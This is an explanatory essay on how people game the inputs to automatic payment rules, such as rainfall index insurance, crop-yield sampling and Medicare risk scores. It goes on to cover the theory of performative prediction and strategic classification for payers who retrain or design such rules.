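# Manipulation incentives when model outputs trigger payments to those who supply inputs

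## How a measurement becomes a payment, and where it can be gamed

Many payments follow automatically from a measurement. A drought insurer pays farmers when rainfall drops below a stated level. A government pays a health plan more for members whose records show more illness, and an aid agency sends cash to households that a statistical model predicts to be poor. Nobody has to judge each case, so such payments are quick and cheap to administer. But anyone who can influence the measurement can also influence the payment. Gaming means changing a model's inputs to get a better payment, rather than to reflect a real change in conditions. The "model" may be a formula printed in a contract or a program that has learned its rule from data.

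### What an index insurer measures

Conventional crop insurance covers a farmer's actual loss, so someone has to establish that loss. J-PAL's *make it rain* (2016), a bulletin from a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, notes that this is feasible where farms are large, sell to few buyers and keep sales records. With many smallholders it usually costs too much. Index insurance instead pays when a measured index, such as rainfall or average yield in an area, crosses a set level, called the trigger, whatever the holder's own loss. Insurers first offered weather versions in the early 2000s and by 2016 were marketing them to farmers in more than fifteen countries.

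Past the trigger, the payment usually grows with the shortfall. In the typical drought contract that J-PAL describes, it grows until rainfall reaches a second, lower threshold, which represents total crop failure and brings a lump sum. Other contracts pay in steps. One policy sold in three Indian states in 2010 and 2011 covered a late monsoon, paying 300 rupees for a delay of 15 to 20 days, 750 rupees for 20 to 25 days, and 1,200 rupees for 25 to 40 days. The payment schedule determines where manipulation is profitable. When the payment rises continuously, each millimetre of missing rain adds to it, whereas under the monsoon policy one more day of recorded delay adds 450 rupees at the twentieth day and nothing at the eighteenth.

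Designers had good reasons to expect that an index would solve old problems with crop insurance, including moral hazard, where insured people take less care, or cause damage, because their losses are covered. Suppose that weeding costs a farmer $50 and saves $80 of crop. An uninsured farmer weeds, but a farmer whose insurer covers every loss has no reason to, because the insurer would replace the lost $80. Under a rainfall index, the payment doesn't depend on the state of the field, so the farmer still gains $80 of crop by weeding. Insured farmers may still switch to riskier crops, as they did in the three trials in J-PAL's review that measured production decisions. This doesn't affect the rainfall reading, and J-PAL counts it as a benefit where the riskier crop yields more profit on average.

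Claims also become cheap to settle, because one reading determines the payment for every policyholder in the area. The bulletin lists "no adverse selection" among the advantages, meaning that people don't buy cover or choose terms where they know the insurer has underpriced their risk. J-PAL reasons that a farmer's own characteristics do not affect the chance of a payout, so high-risk farmers have no special reason to sign up. That is right about the farmer's skill and soil, but it does not account for what the farmer may know about the index itself or the choices that the contract leaves open.

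The drawback is basis risk, the risk that the index doesn't match the holder's real loss, so that a loss goes unpaid or a payment comes without a loss. This risk grows with distance from the instrument, and farmers know it. When researchers in Uttar Pradesh randomly varied the location of weather stations, demand for the insurance dropped by 6.4 percent for each extra kilometre farmers believed they were from the station. Insurers therefore have a strong commercial reason to measure closer to the farm, but doing so also makes the instrument easier for the farmer to tamper with.

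### The arithmetic of a payout

The United States has insured pasture against low rainfall in this way since 2007. The Risk Management Agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs the plan, and private companies sell the policies. USDA Risk Management Agency's *Summary Overview of Rainfall Index Insurance plan for Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage* (2024) explains that the plan divides the country into grid cells measuring a quarter of a degree of latitude by a quarter of a degree of longitude. Policyholders choose which of the year's eleven two-month intervals to insure. For each cell and interval, the agency sets an expected index of 100, representing average rainfall since 1948, and later publishes a final index based on recorded rainfall. Nobody inspects the pasture, and the agency tells buyers that they can lose forage and receive nothing, or receive a payment after a good season.

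The rainfall data come from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and climate agency. Since it began, the plan has used a data set from NOAA's Climate Prediction Center, which interpolates a daily value for the whole cell from readings at four or more reporting stations near its centre. For the 2027 crop year, the plan moves to data from another NOAA office, the National Centers for Environmental Information. The USDA Risk Management Agency (2026) announced that the plan's grid and structure will not change.

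The trigger is the expected index multiplied by a coverage level that the holder picks, from 70 to 90 percent. The payment rule is short:

**payment = (trigger − final index) ÷ trigger × insured amount**

The fraction applies only when the final index is below the trigger. It appears in section 8 of USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index Plan Common Policy, Basic Provisions* (2026). The edition for crop year 2021, USDA Risk Management Agency's *Rainfall Index Plan Common Policy*, has the same fraction and multiplies it by the insured amount in the next clause.

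For example, a holder might have $300,000 insured in one interval, with an expected index of 100 and 90 percent coverage, which puts the trigger at 90.

| Final index | Shortfall ÷ trigger | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or above | 0 | $0 |
| 80 | 10 ÷ 90 = 11.1% | $33,333 |
| 60 | 30 ÷ 90 = 33.3% | $100,000 |

Pushing the index from 80 to 60 raises the payment by about $67,000. Only points below the trigger add to the payment, at $3,333 each, so a holder gains more from lowering the index in a dry season than in a wet one.

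The coverage level has no effect on the payment per index point. The insured amount is the product of a county value per acre, the coverage level, a "productivity factor", the acres, the holder's share in the crop and the percentage of value that the holder assigns to the interval. Let *c* be the coverage level, *V* the product of the other factors and *I* the final index. The insured amount is then *cV*, the trigger is 100*c*, and the payment simplifies to *V* × (*c* − *I*/100). One index point is therefore worth *V*/100 at any coverage level. A holder who drops from 90 to 70 percent coverage on the same land insures $233,333. That holder receives nothing at an index of 80 and $33,333 at 60, but each point between 70 and 60 still brings $3,333. The productivity factor does change the payment per point. The holder may set it anywhere from 60 to 150 percent, and a point of missing rain is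 worth two and a half times as much at the top of that range as at the bottom.

Suppose, as a simplification, that four gauges count equally and each would show 80 without tampering. If one records no rain, the average falls by twenty points to 60. The real interpolation reduces each gauge's influence but doesn't remove it. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Annual Forage Program and Followup on Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage Program Recommendations* reported evidence of tampering at 11 gauges in 2019. A payment triggered by tampering goes to every holder in the cell, including neighbours who did nothing and may know nothing about it, so a list of recipients is little help in identifying who tampered with the gauge.

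The rules on finality add to the reward for manipulation. Under the 2021 edition, the insurer pays within 60 days of publication. A published index can be changed only if NOAA reports an error in writing, the agency's administrator finds a change warranted, and less than a year has passed. Farmers need that certainty for a policy to be worth buying, but it also limits the time in which anyone can undo a false reading.

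### Three ways to gain

Someone who wants more money from such a rule can change their real behaviour, falsify the record, or choose contract terms that the model misprices.

The first method doesn't work on rain, but it does work on many other indices. For example, insurance might cover the average yield of an area with 100 equal farms, where each farmer has cover for the full value of the trigger yield and the average is already below the trigger. A farmer who neglects the crop and loses $100 of harvest lowers the average by $1, and so gets only $1 back. A farmer acting alone therefore has no good reason to do this. But if all 100 farmers neglect their crops equally, each loses $100 of harvest, recovers $100 from the insurance, and saves labour and fertiliser. An area index therefore protects much better against neglect by one farmer than against neglect by agreement. If the area contains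 only one farm, the protection disappears and the contract is ordinary crop insurance.

Neglect does real damage, but people can also change an input without changing the condition that the payer cares about. For example, if an aid programme's model uses few phone calls as a sign of poverty, an applicant can get a payment by making fewer calls, without being any poorer.

Falsification is gaming that alters the record or the instrument but not the thing being measured, such as blocking a gauge, inventing a yield or submitting a photograph of somebody else's ruined field. It is usually fraud, whereas a change in behaviour often breaks no rule. It can also be much cheaper, because a farmer who ruins a harvest loses the crop, while one who falsely reports a ruined harvest runs only some risk of discovery. The manipulation cost, meaning what it costs a person to shift an input by a given amount,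 therefore depends on the method as much as on the input. Even the US rainfall plan has inputs that only the holder reports, including acreage, share and the location of the land. The insurer relies on inspection of these inputs and on repayment after an error is found.

Choosing terms is adverse selection, and it doesn't falsify any input. Under the American plan, a holder whose land crosses a cell boundary can place it in either cell or split it between them. The holder also distributes the insured value over the intervals. The premium for each interval is based on the pooled rainfall record, and a buyer may know more than that record contains. *Climate Effects on Rainfall Index Insurance Purchase Decisions* compared expected payoffs in different phases of El Niño, the Pacific climate cycle that shifts rainfall across North America, and concluded that picking intervals to suit the phase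 may return more than picking them on the pooled record. The trade outlet Oklahoma Farm Report has publicly advised ranchers to study how variable the index has been in their own cell before they select intervals.

Errors in the insured value can also let producers profit, even when they report their acreage accurately and nobody tampers with the rainfall data. In the related plan for annually planted forage, the USDA Office of Inspector General found that producers in two states received over $34 million from 2016 through 2018 based on county values set too high for what the land could grow.

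Coble, Goodwin and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Pasture, Rangeland, Forage Rainfall Index Crop Insurance Program*, judged the pasture plan actuarially sound overall, with payouts above premiums in only three of thirteen years. Coverage for particular cells and intervals could still be underpriced. They also found that in 96 percent of counties rainfall had a significant effect on forage in five months of the year or fewer. Because the plan sells cover for all twelve, a rancher can insure months in which the grass hardly depends on rain. The agency has since narrowed the choice a little. Flournoy (2026), in *Rainfall Index Crop Insurance Policy Changes*, told insurers that holders may assign at most 25 percent of value to January and February from the 2027 crop year. The bulletin gives no reason for the cap.

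### Who supplies the input

Which of these methods a person can use depends largely on who makes the record. With a rain gauge, a weather agency owns the data and the farmer has no legitimate part in producing them. To change a reading, the farmer has to interfere with the equipment, which is conspicuous.

A yield sample involves more people. India's national crop insurance programme estimates an area's average yield through crop-cutting experiments, which are sample harvests of small plots. Local officials mark out the plots, have the crop cut and weigh it. The payment rule has the same form as the American one, with a threshold yield in place of the trigger. The official who records the weight receives no payout but works among farmers who do. An insurer's representative at the same plot has the opposite interest to the farmers. A lenient official or a deliberately chosen corner of the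 field is enough to produce a false record, without any tools.

In picture-based insurance, a newer design, the farmer photographs the insured field from the same spot throughout the season, and experts or an image model assess the damage. This reduces basis risk because the photos show the farmer's own crop. But the farmer, who gains from a payout, both takes the photos and manages the crop, and so could neglect the crop or falsify the evidence.

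In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US public health programme for older people, the government pays a plan a base amount for each member multiplied by a risk score, and recorded diagnoses raise the score. Clinicians enter the diagnosis codes, and the plan collects and submits them. For illustration, if the base is $1,000 a month, a condition that adds 0.3 to the score brings the plan an extra $3,600 a year. The plan therefore has a financial incentive to search its files for such conditions. Some of what it finds will be real illness that doctors had failed to write down. The rest is upcoding, which means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than care alone would call for, and so raising the payment. Outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart because diagnosis, unlike reading a rain gauge, involves judgement.

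### When a trained model replaces the formula

Medicare's risk score is already a simple trained model. Statisticians fit it to past spending, giving each condition the weight that best predicted cost. Image models that grade crop damage and programs that estimate poverty from phone records are more elaborate, but they create the same incentive. If a rule pays *f*(*x*) on an input *x*, shifting the input by *d* earns the supplier *f*(*x* + *d*) − *f*(*x*), minus the cost of the shift, whether a person wrote *f* or a computer fitted it to data.

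Using a trained model changes who can work out how an input affects the payment. Any holder of a rainfall policy can do this with the contract and a calculator. A trained model may be secret, or too complicated for even its operators to predict what one more input would do. A farmer who sends in one set of photographs each season learns almost nothing about such a rule. An agent who handles thousands of claims, or a health plan with a million members, can compare submissions with payments and estimate quite well how much a change in the input changes the payment. Secrecy therefore tends to favour organisations that see many cases over individuals. Publishing the rule reduces that advantage and lets more people check the payer's work. As a small example, the rainfall plan's new data files open in a spreadsheet, whereas the old ones needed special software.

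Training also widens the range of things worth manipulating. Someone writing a formula normally picks a quantity clearly linked to the loss, but a trained model uses whatever predicted well in past data, which may include details that are trivial to change, such as the number of calls on a phone bill.

Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, gives a reason for this. People chose their past behaviour under the old rules, so relationships estimated from that behaviour cannot reliably predict what they will do under new ones.

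The rainfall record fits both descriptions. NOAA's measurements go back to the 1940s, when no insurance claim depended on them. The USDA Office of Inspector General says that using them for insurance has "monetized rainfall measurements". The plan's premiums are based mostly on readings that no rancher had an insurance motive to alter, but some ranchers do have a motive to alter the readings that determine payouts.

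## Theory: what happens when a model keeps learning from gamed inputs

Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique explain why a model trained on honest data becomes unreliable once money depends on its outputs. They do not cover what happens when the payer retrains the model on gamed data. The new model rewards different inputs, people change what they submit, and the payer retrains again. Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict. Its central questions are whether repeated retraining converges on a stable model and, if so, how good that model is. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized both questions in *Performative Prediction*, and most later work builds on that paper.

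### A model and the data it causes

In ordinary machine learning, the statistician draws records from a fixed population, picks the model with the lowest average error on them, and assumes new records will resemble the old ones. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with a function called the distribution map. For a model with settings θ, the map gives D(θ), the distribution of records once that model is in use. If Medicare stopped paying extra for a certain diagnosis, for instance, health plans would presumably record it less often, so the old and new payment models would have different distributions D(θ).

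The map covers more than gaming, because D(θ) describes inputs and outcomes together. Gaming changes only the input, but a prediction can also change the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that it causes:

**PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z drawn from D(θ)**

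Here ℓ is the loss on one record, such as the squared difference between the payment made and the payment due. The difficulty is that θ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the error on each record and which records the model receives.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it causes, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. A payer can check for stability by retraining the model and seeing whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a payer can't check for optimality this way, because they would have to know how people would respond to every other model.

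Stable and optimal models usually differ, because retraining takes people's present behaviour as given, while the optimal model allows for how that behaviour would change. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads drifts towards the model's prediction. With a true effect of 0.2 and a drift of 0.1, their formulas give a stable slope of 0.22 and an optimal slope of 0.25. The optimal slope is steeper because more extreme predictions make this coin easier to predict. Gaming tends to have the opposite effect, since a steeper payment rule makes the inputs less informative.

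### When retraining settles

How far people shift their inputs depends on the cost of manipulation. A common formula sets the cost of a shift of size *s* at *s*²/(2*g*), where *g* measures how easily the person can game the input. The first small shift costs almost nothing, and each further one costs more than the last. If the payment rises by *b* for each unit of input, the person's net gain is *bs* − *s*²/(2*g*), which is greatest at *s* = *bg*. With *b* = 2 and *g* = 3, the best shift is 6 units, which costs 6 and adds 12 to the payment. Doubling *b* doubles the shift and quadruples its cost.

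The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges, from any starting point, to a single stable model:

**ε < γ / β**

The sensitivity ε limits how far the population of records can move when the model changes by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the smallest average distance that records must be moved to turn one population into the other. If everyone has the same manipulation cost under the formula above, ε equals their ease of gaming.

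The smoothness β limits how much a record's influence on the model can change when the record or the model changes by one unit. Without such a limit, a slight shift in the data could change the fitted model a lot.

The strong convexity γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature around its lowest point. A loss with high γ is shaped like a steep bowl and has one clear best model. When γ is low, the bottom is nearly flat, so many models fit almost equally well and a small change in the data can move the best one far.

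The proof combines these limits. Two models a distance *d* apart cause data at most ε*d* apart. By smoothness, the resulting pulls differ by at most βε*d*, and by the curvature, the two retrained models are at most βε*d*/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most βε/γ. If that multiplier is 0.5, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original distance.

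Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the conditions is dropped, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples the loss is linear, so the best model always lies at one end of the permitted range, and retraining jumps between the two ends forever, however weak the response to the model. Regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, restores the curvature that a linear loss lacks.

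A further theorem limits the distance between any stable model and any optimal one to 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit. With *L* and γ both at 1 and a sensitivity ε of 0.05, the two models are within 0.1 of each other. If people barely respond to the model, a payer can therefore retrain it without separately searching for an optimal one. The bound is too loose to be useful when people respond strongly, which is when a payer most needs a guarantee.

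Searching for the optimal model directly is harder. Performative risk can be shaped like a hill even when all the conditions for convergence hold, so a search that reduces the risk in small steps may not reach the optimal model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that most research has focused on stability, and that optimality requires much stricter conditions.

### One payment rule, retrained

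For example, suppose a programme wants to pay people in proportion to their need, which has a variance of 1 across the population. When it pays, it can't observe need, only an input that would equal need if nobody gamed it. It pays an intercept *a* plus a slope *b* times that input. Each person shifts the input by *b* times their own ease of gaming, which is unrelated to need and has variance *v*. The programme later learns everyone's true need, so it can retrain.

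Under slope *b*, the inputs have variance 1 + *vb*², of which only the 1 reflects need. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, divides the useful part by the whole, so retraining replaces *b* with

**1 / (1 + *vb*²)**

When a model's output responds steeply to an input, people game that input more, which makes it less informative and leads the model to fit a flatter slope the next time it is retrained. There is little gaming once the slope is flat, so the following retraining makes it steeper again.

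The error has two parts. A slope below 1 leaves a share 1 − *b* of the differences in need unpaid, and gaming adds *b*² times each person's ease to their payment. With the intercept set to get the average right, the mean squared error is

**(1 − *b*)² + *vb*⁴**

The results for *v* = 1 are as follows.

| Rule | Slope | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Same payment for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
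| Naive: trained before anyone gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Stable | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Optimal | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The naive rule fits the old data perfectly, but once in use it predicts no better than a rule that ignores the input. Retraining removes about two thirds of the error. The slope starts at 1 and moves with each retraining to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, approaching 0.68 in smaller and smaller swings.

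At the third retraining, the slope of 0.61 is almost optimal, with an error of 0.29. The programme cannot detect this, because a slope of 0.73 fits the resulting data better. When it switches to 0.73, people adjust their inputs and the error rises to 0.36. Tests on past data are misleading in the same way. The slope of 0.80 has an error of only 0.20 on the data used to fit it, but 0.45 in use. To keep the optimal slope, a programme has to commit to it and ignore the apparent gains from refitting.

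With a larger *v*, the slope may keep swinging. Close to the stable slope *b*, each round multiplies the remaining gap by 2(1 − *b*) and reverses its direction. The gap shrinks only if *b* is above one half, which requires *v* below 4. (This limit comes from the example's formula. The general theorem doesn't apply directly, because the squared error on a single record is not strongly convex in slope and intercept together.) At *v* = 9, retraining ends up alternating between slopes of about 0.87 and 0.13. The error is 5.24 in the steep rounds, about five times the error from paying everyone the same, and 0.76 in the flat ones. Plain retraining never reaches the stable slope of 0.40, where the error is 0.60, or the optimal slope of one third, where the error is 0.56.

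This damage comes from the variance in the ease of gaming. If everyone had an ease of 1, a slope of 1 would raise every input by one unit and leave the differences between people unchanged. The next retraining would lower the intercept by 1, and everyone would receive the right amount. If instead half the people have an ease of 0 and half an ease of 2, the variance is 1, as in the table. The intercept can still subtract only the average shift, so of two people with equal need, the one who can't game receives one unit too little and the one who games easily receives one unit too much.

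Equal gaming leaves the model's accuracy intact, but by the cost formula, each person in the uniform population spends half a unit on a shift that brings no net gain. Anyone who stopped alone would save that half unit but lose a whole unit of payment, so nobody stops.

### Repairs and limits

Retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one fixes some of the failures of plain retraining. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that it converges for a broader class of problems. In the worked example at *v* = 9, a slope fitted to the last two rounds together, with a separate intercept for each, stops swinging between extremes and converges to 0.40, which is still the stable slope and not the optimal one.

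*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), by a co-author of the 2020 paper, examines what happens when the model's influence is strong. It assumes that the outcome has one part that the model can't affect, such as the quality of a video, and another part proportional to the model's prediction. For example, a platform that displays a video prominently because it expects people to watch it will raise the viewing time. Hardt proved that a large enough penalty on the size of the predictions makes retraining converge, however strong this feedback is. The final model ranks items by the part it can't affect, even if that part is comparatively weak.

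Hardt's guarantee covers the ranking but not the level. That may be enough for an aid programme that gives the same grant to the poorest fifth of applicants, but a crop insurer has to get the amount right. Hardt shows how to recover the level from three successive models, provided the strength of the feedback stays constant. If it drifts, the calculation needs further assumptions.

The gaming in the worked example falls outside Hardt's assumptions because the retrained slope depends on the square of the old one, but a penalty still helps. At *v* = 9, a penalty that halves each newly fitted slope makes retraining converge to a slope of 0.29, with an error of 0.57. This is better than the unpenalised stable slope and very near the optimum. Paying less for each unit of input reduces both the gaming and the swings.

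Other recent results limit what any such remedy can achieve in general. The convergence theorem no longer applies once the multiplier εβ/γ passes 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model then becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known fast general method. This holds even when the multiplier is barely above 1, the loss is squared error and the response is linear in the model. It is a worst-case result and matters mainly for models with many coefficients. With a single slope, a payer who knew *v* could find the stable value by solving one equation.

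Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, studied what a payer can know about the uncertainty in its estimates. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible values instead of a single estimate, such as a range that contains the true loss nine times in ten. Its guarantee requires new cases to come from the same population as the old ones, and gaming breaks that condition. They looked for sets that would be valid at the stable model, which retraining no longer changes. They defined sensitivity, *L*, as the greatest change in the probability of any event when the model changes by one unit. If *L* is 1 or more, no method using a finite sample can guarantee both the promised coverage and a set that excludes any possible value.

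The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the chance of a loss is always slightly higher than the model in use predicts, and in the second, always slightly lower. Data collected under any one model look almost the same in both, yet the stable prediction is near-certain loss in the first and near-certain safety in the second. A payer with limited data can't tell which world it is in, so it must either risk being badly wrong or offer a set that contains every outcome.

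When the sensitivity *L* is below 1, guarantees are possible, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)². A population with a sensitivity of 0.5 requires four times as much data as one that doesn't respond, and a sensitivity of 0.9 requires a hundred times as much. In a lending example, Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate *L* as the effect of a loan on repayment multiplied by the density of applicants near the cut-off. By the same reasoning, a payment rule is harder to assess when many people are close to its threshold.

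This *L* differs from the ε of the earlier theorem because a slight change to every record hardly affects the earth mover's distance but can greatly change the probability of a narrowly defined event. When *L* is above 1, the result rules out a guarantee that covers all possible responses of that strength, but a payer who knows more about how people behave may do better.

### What tests on real data there are

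Someone would have to measure a real scheme's distribution map to find out which side of these thresholds it is on. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of nobody who has done this. It would mean deploying a series of different models on real people and recording the response to each, which is slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. The data would cover only the models tried, so they would be of little use to anyone who later wanted a different kind of model.

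Researchers usually take a real but static data set and add a formula for how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues did this with the credit histories of 18,357 people. They assumed that people could change three of the ten inputs in response to the model, including the number of open credit lines, at the quadratic manipulation cost described above. Retraining converged within a few rounds when gaming was hard and failed to converge when it was easy. They also tried taking one small corrective step per round instead of refitting fully. This converged at low sensitivities even though none of the values they tested met the theoretical condition, so the condition can be stricter than necessary in practice. The experiment tests the mathematics on realistic inputs, but not whether borrowers behave as the formula assumes.

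*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and reaches a similar judgement. It finds that many proposed solutions have been shown to work only on theoretical models or synthetic data, and it calls for comparisons in real cases. An experiment in Kenya that paid people according to an algorithm's prediction is a rare source of data on how people respond, and researchers could use that data to simulate retraining. For crop insurance, no one has measured the thresholds in the theorems.

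### Which assumptions fail for insurance

The basic theory assumes that people respond to the exact settings of the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for most applications. Most borrowers, for example, never see a bank's formula. The assumption suits index insurance rather well, though, because policyholders can read the payment formula in their contract.

The assumption of a smooth response is less realistic. Under the quadratic cost, a slightly higher payment brings slightly more gaming. But tampering with an instrument has a largely fixed cost, because the risk of prosecution for blocking a gauge is about the same whether it misses a little rain or a lot. Suppose a holder can take 20 points off a rainfall index by blocking one gauge, and values the trouble and risk at $50,000. At $2,499 per index point, the holder leaves the gauge alone. At $2,501, the holder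 blocks it and the index falls by 20 points. No finite ε describes such a jump. Contracts that pay in steps, like the Indian monsoon policy, also create jumps.

These jumps can smooth out when many people respond to a decision rule. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) showed that perfectly informed, rational people would produce abrupt changes in the overall response, and noted that such changes often don't appear in practice. They also found that the usual account of rational gaming is fragile, because the desirable stable models cease to exist if any fraction of the population is less than perfectly strategic. They proposed instead that people respond with some error, which smooths the total response and makes stable points more robust. This is a reasonable description of thousands of applicants acting on rumours about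 an aid formula, but a poor one of a few ranchers who share a rain gauge and know exactly what a dry reading is worth.

The theory also assumes many small agents, none of whom can move the model alone. Each takes the current rule as given and ignores the effect of their own data on the next version. A health plan with a million members has no reason to ignore that effect. It could record a profitable diagnosis less often this year if recording it freely would lead the government to cut the payment for it later. In index insurance, all policyholders in a cell share one reading, so a single person with access to a gauge can change the input for all of them, and their errors then no longer average out.

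The basic theory also assumes that a given model leads to the same data whenever the payer deploys it. In practice, gaming spreads as people learn what works, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a population may take years to adapt to a new lending rule. An insurer that collects data once a year may retrain several times before people have fully adapted to its first model. Extensions of the theory let the data depend on the previous round as well as the current model. Retraining provably converges in these extensions under similar conditions, which still require a smooth response.

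Many index contracts are never retrained. The American pasture plan's formula has a fixed slope, and the agency re-estimates only the expected rainfall and the premiums. Such a plan never makes the correction that reduced the error in the worked example from 1.00 to 0.32. It avoids the swings, but it has to rely on the cost of manipulation for protection.

Falsified instruments are a deeper problem for the theory because they can leave a programme with no accurate record to learn from. In the worked example, the programme learned everyone's true need after paying, so it could find by retraining that the input had become a poor guide, and reduce the slope. Under a rainfall contract, the reading that determines the payment is also the only record of what happened. If the programme in the example had to use the gamed input as its measure of need, it would fit the input to itself at every retraining,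 obtain a slope of 1 and find no error. With *v* = 1 the true error would be at least 1.00, as bad as under the naive rule, and more data of the same kind would not reveal it. To detect the problem, the payer would need a separate measurement that the people being paid can't alter, such as a harvest weighed by someone with no stake in the result.

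## Theory: payment rules that allow for gaming in advance

Retraining corrects a payment rule after people have responded to it. A payer can instead forecast the response, choose the rule that will work best once people have reacted, and commit to it. A rule trained on such a forecast is called strategy-robust. Economists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side makes a move it can't take back and the other side then responds. A printed insurance contract is a commitment of this kind, because the insurer can't change the formula once the season has begun.

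### Moving the cut-off

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard game for rules that accept or reject. One player, Jury, publishes a rule. The other, Contestant, sees it and may change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it wins acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of people whose classification is correct for their original features.

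In their opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better. Parents can respond by buying books that nobody reads. Suppose that a book costs $10, a place is worth $300 to every family, and the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books. If it requires 100 books, families with more than 70 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 130, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worthwhile to qualify, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

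Hardt and colleagues proved that this approach works for any "separable" cost. In the simplest case, each set of features is assigned a number, and moving from one set to another costs the difference between their numbers, or nothing if the new number is lower. Everyone who games then moves to the accepted set with the lowest number. Jury loses nothing by also accepting every set whose number is at least as high, so even an elaborate rule reduces to a single cut-off on that number. Jury needs to know the cost function, but it can find the best cut-off from a sample of correctly labelled cases.

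*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs seem unrealistic because they make movement between any two points free in at least one direction. A farmer, for instance, pays to rescue a failing crop and also loses money by ruining a healthy one.

Hardt and colleagues showed that without separability, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, even if Jury knows the right answer for every person. No fast general method therefore exists unless P = NP. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a population where every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5. Since acceptance is worth 2, people make only the cheaper moves. Accepting one point lets in all its near neighbours, deserving or not, and to do appreciably better than rejecting everyone, Jury must find a set of points that solves the puzzle. Because of this difficulty, Anagnostides and colleagues defined a weaker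 target, a "strategic local optimum". The hardness result concerns the worst case, and a payment rule with one or two inputs is unlikely to be that hard to optimise.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed costs for the spammers, such as the revenue lost by removing a link, and simulated the gaming. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the cost function used in training was wrong. Because no real spammer responded to the classifier, the test is evidence that the method tolerates errors in the assumed costs, but it provides little evidence of how spammers actually behave.

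A higher bar also costs honest people money. In the school example, a family with 110 books has to buy 20 more to get the place the school meant it to have. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) showed that stricter cut-offs benefit the institution at the expense of the people it classifies. The method also relies on families facing similar costs. If some can borrow books for free and others can't afford any more, a bar of 130 admits the borrowers and shuts out poorer families with 110.

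### Using manipulable data less

Many payments vary in size with an input, so the payer has to choose a slope (how much the payment changes with the input) as well as a cut-off. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a payer who wants each payment to match a person's true condition and pays in proportion to one input. The retraining example is one case of this model, and people respond to the slope in the same way. In that example, the slope settled at 0.68, although 0.59 would have been better.

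Their main result is that a payer should commit to a flatter slope than the stable one. The proof splits the error into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the payer made the best linear use of the gamed inputs. Misallocation is the extra error from not using them in the best way. At the stable slope, misallocation is at its minimum of zero, so a slightly flatter slope hardly increases it, but reduces information loss by more because it discourages gaming. In the retraining example, moving from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts information loss from 0.318 to 0.258 and raises misallocation from zero to 0.031, so the total error drops to 0.289.

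The payer then has to resist refitting the rule to the new data. Frankel and Kartik point out that this is harder under competition. A bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses business to banks that don't, whereas a government programme or a dominant search engine can keep its rule.

If ease of gaming is unrelated to true condition, the optimal payment rule has a slope between 79 and 100 percent of the stable rule's slope, and it is closest to 79 percent where gaming is easiest. The gain from flattening the rule can be much larger if the people with the lowest true values game the most, because gaming then makes everyone's inputs more alike. In an extreme case, the stable rule does almost no better than equal payments for all, while the optimal rule is almost perfect.

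How much to flatten the rule depends on what the payer values. A payer who also cares about the effort people waste on gaming should flatten it further. A school that wants pupils to study for its test may prefer a steeper rule, because the studying is itself useful. Flattening does not improve accuracy if everyone games with equal ease.

### Several inputs at once

Most scores combine several inputs, some easier to game than others. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to this case and separates the party that computes the score from the one that acts on it. For example, a credit-scoring company sees a borrower's features and publishes one number, and a lender sees only that number and makes the decision that seems best given it.

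The model again assumes a quadratic manipulation cost. It also assumes that people who are good at distorting one feature are, if anything, good at distorting others, and that this ability is unrelated to their true quality. Ball considers only linear scores and a family of bell-like distributions for which the best prediction is linear.

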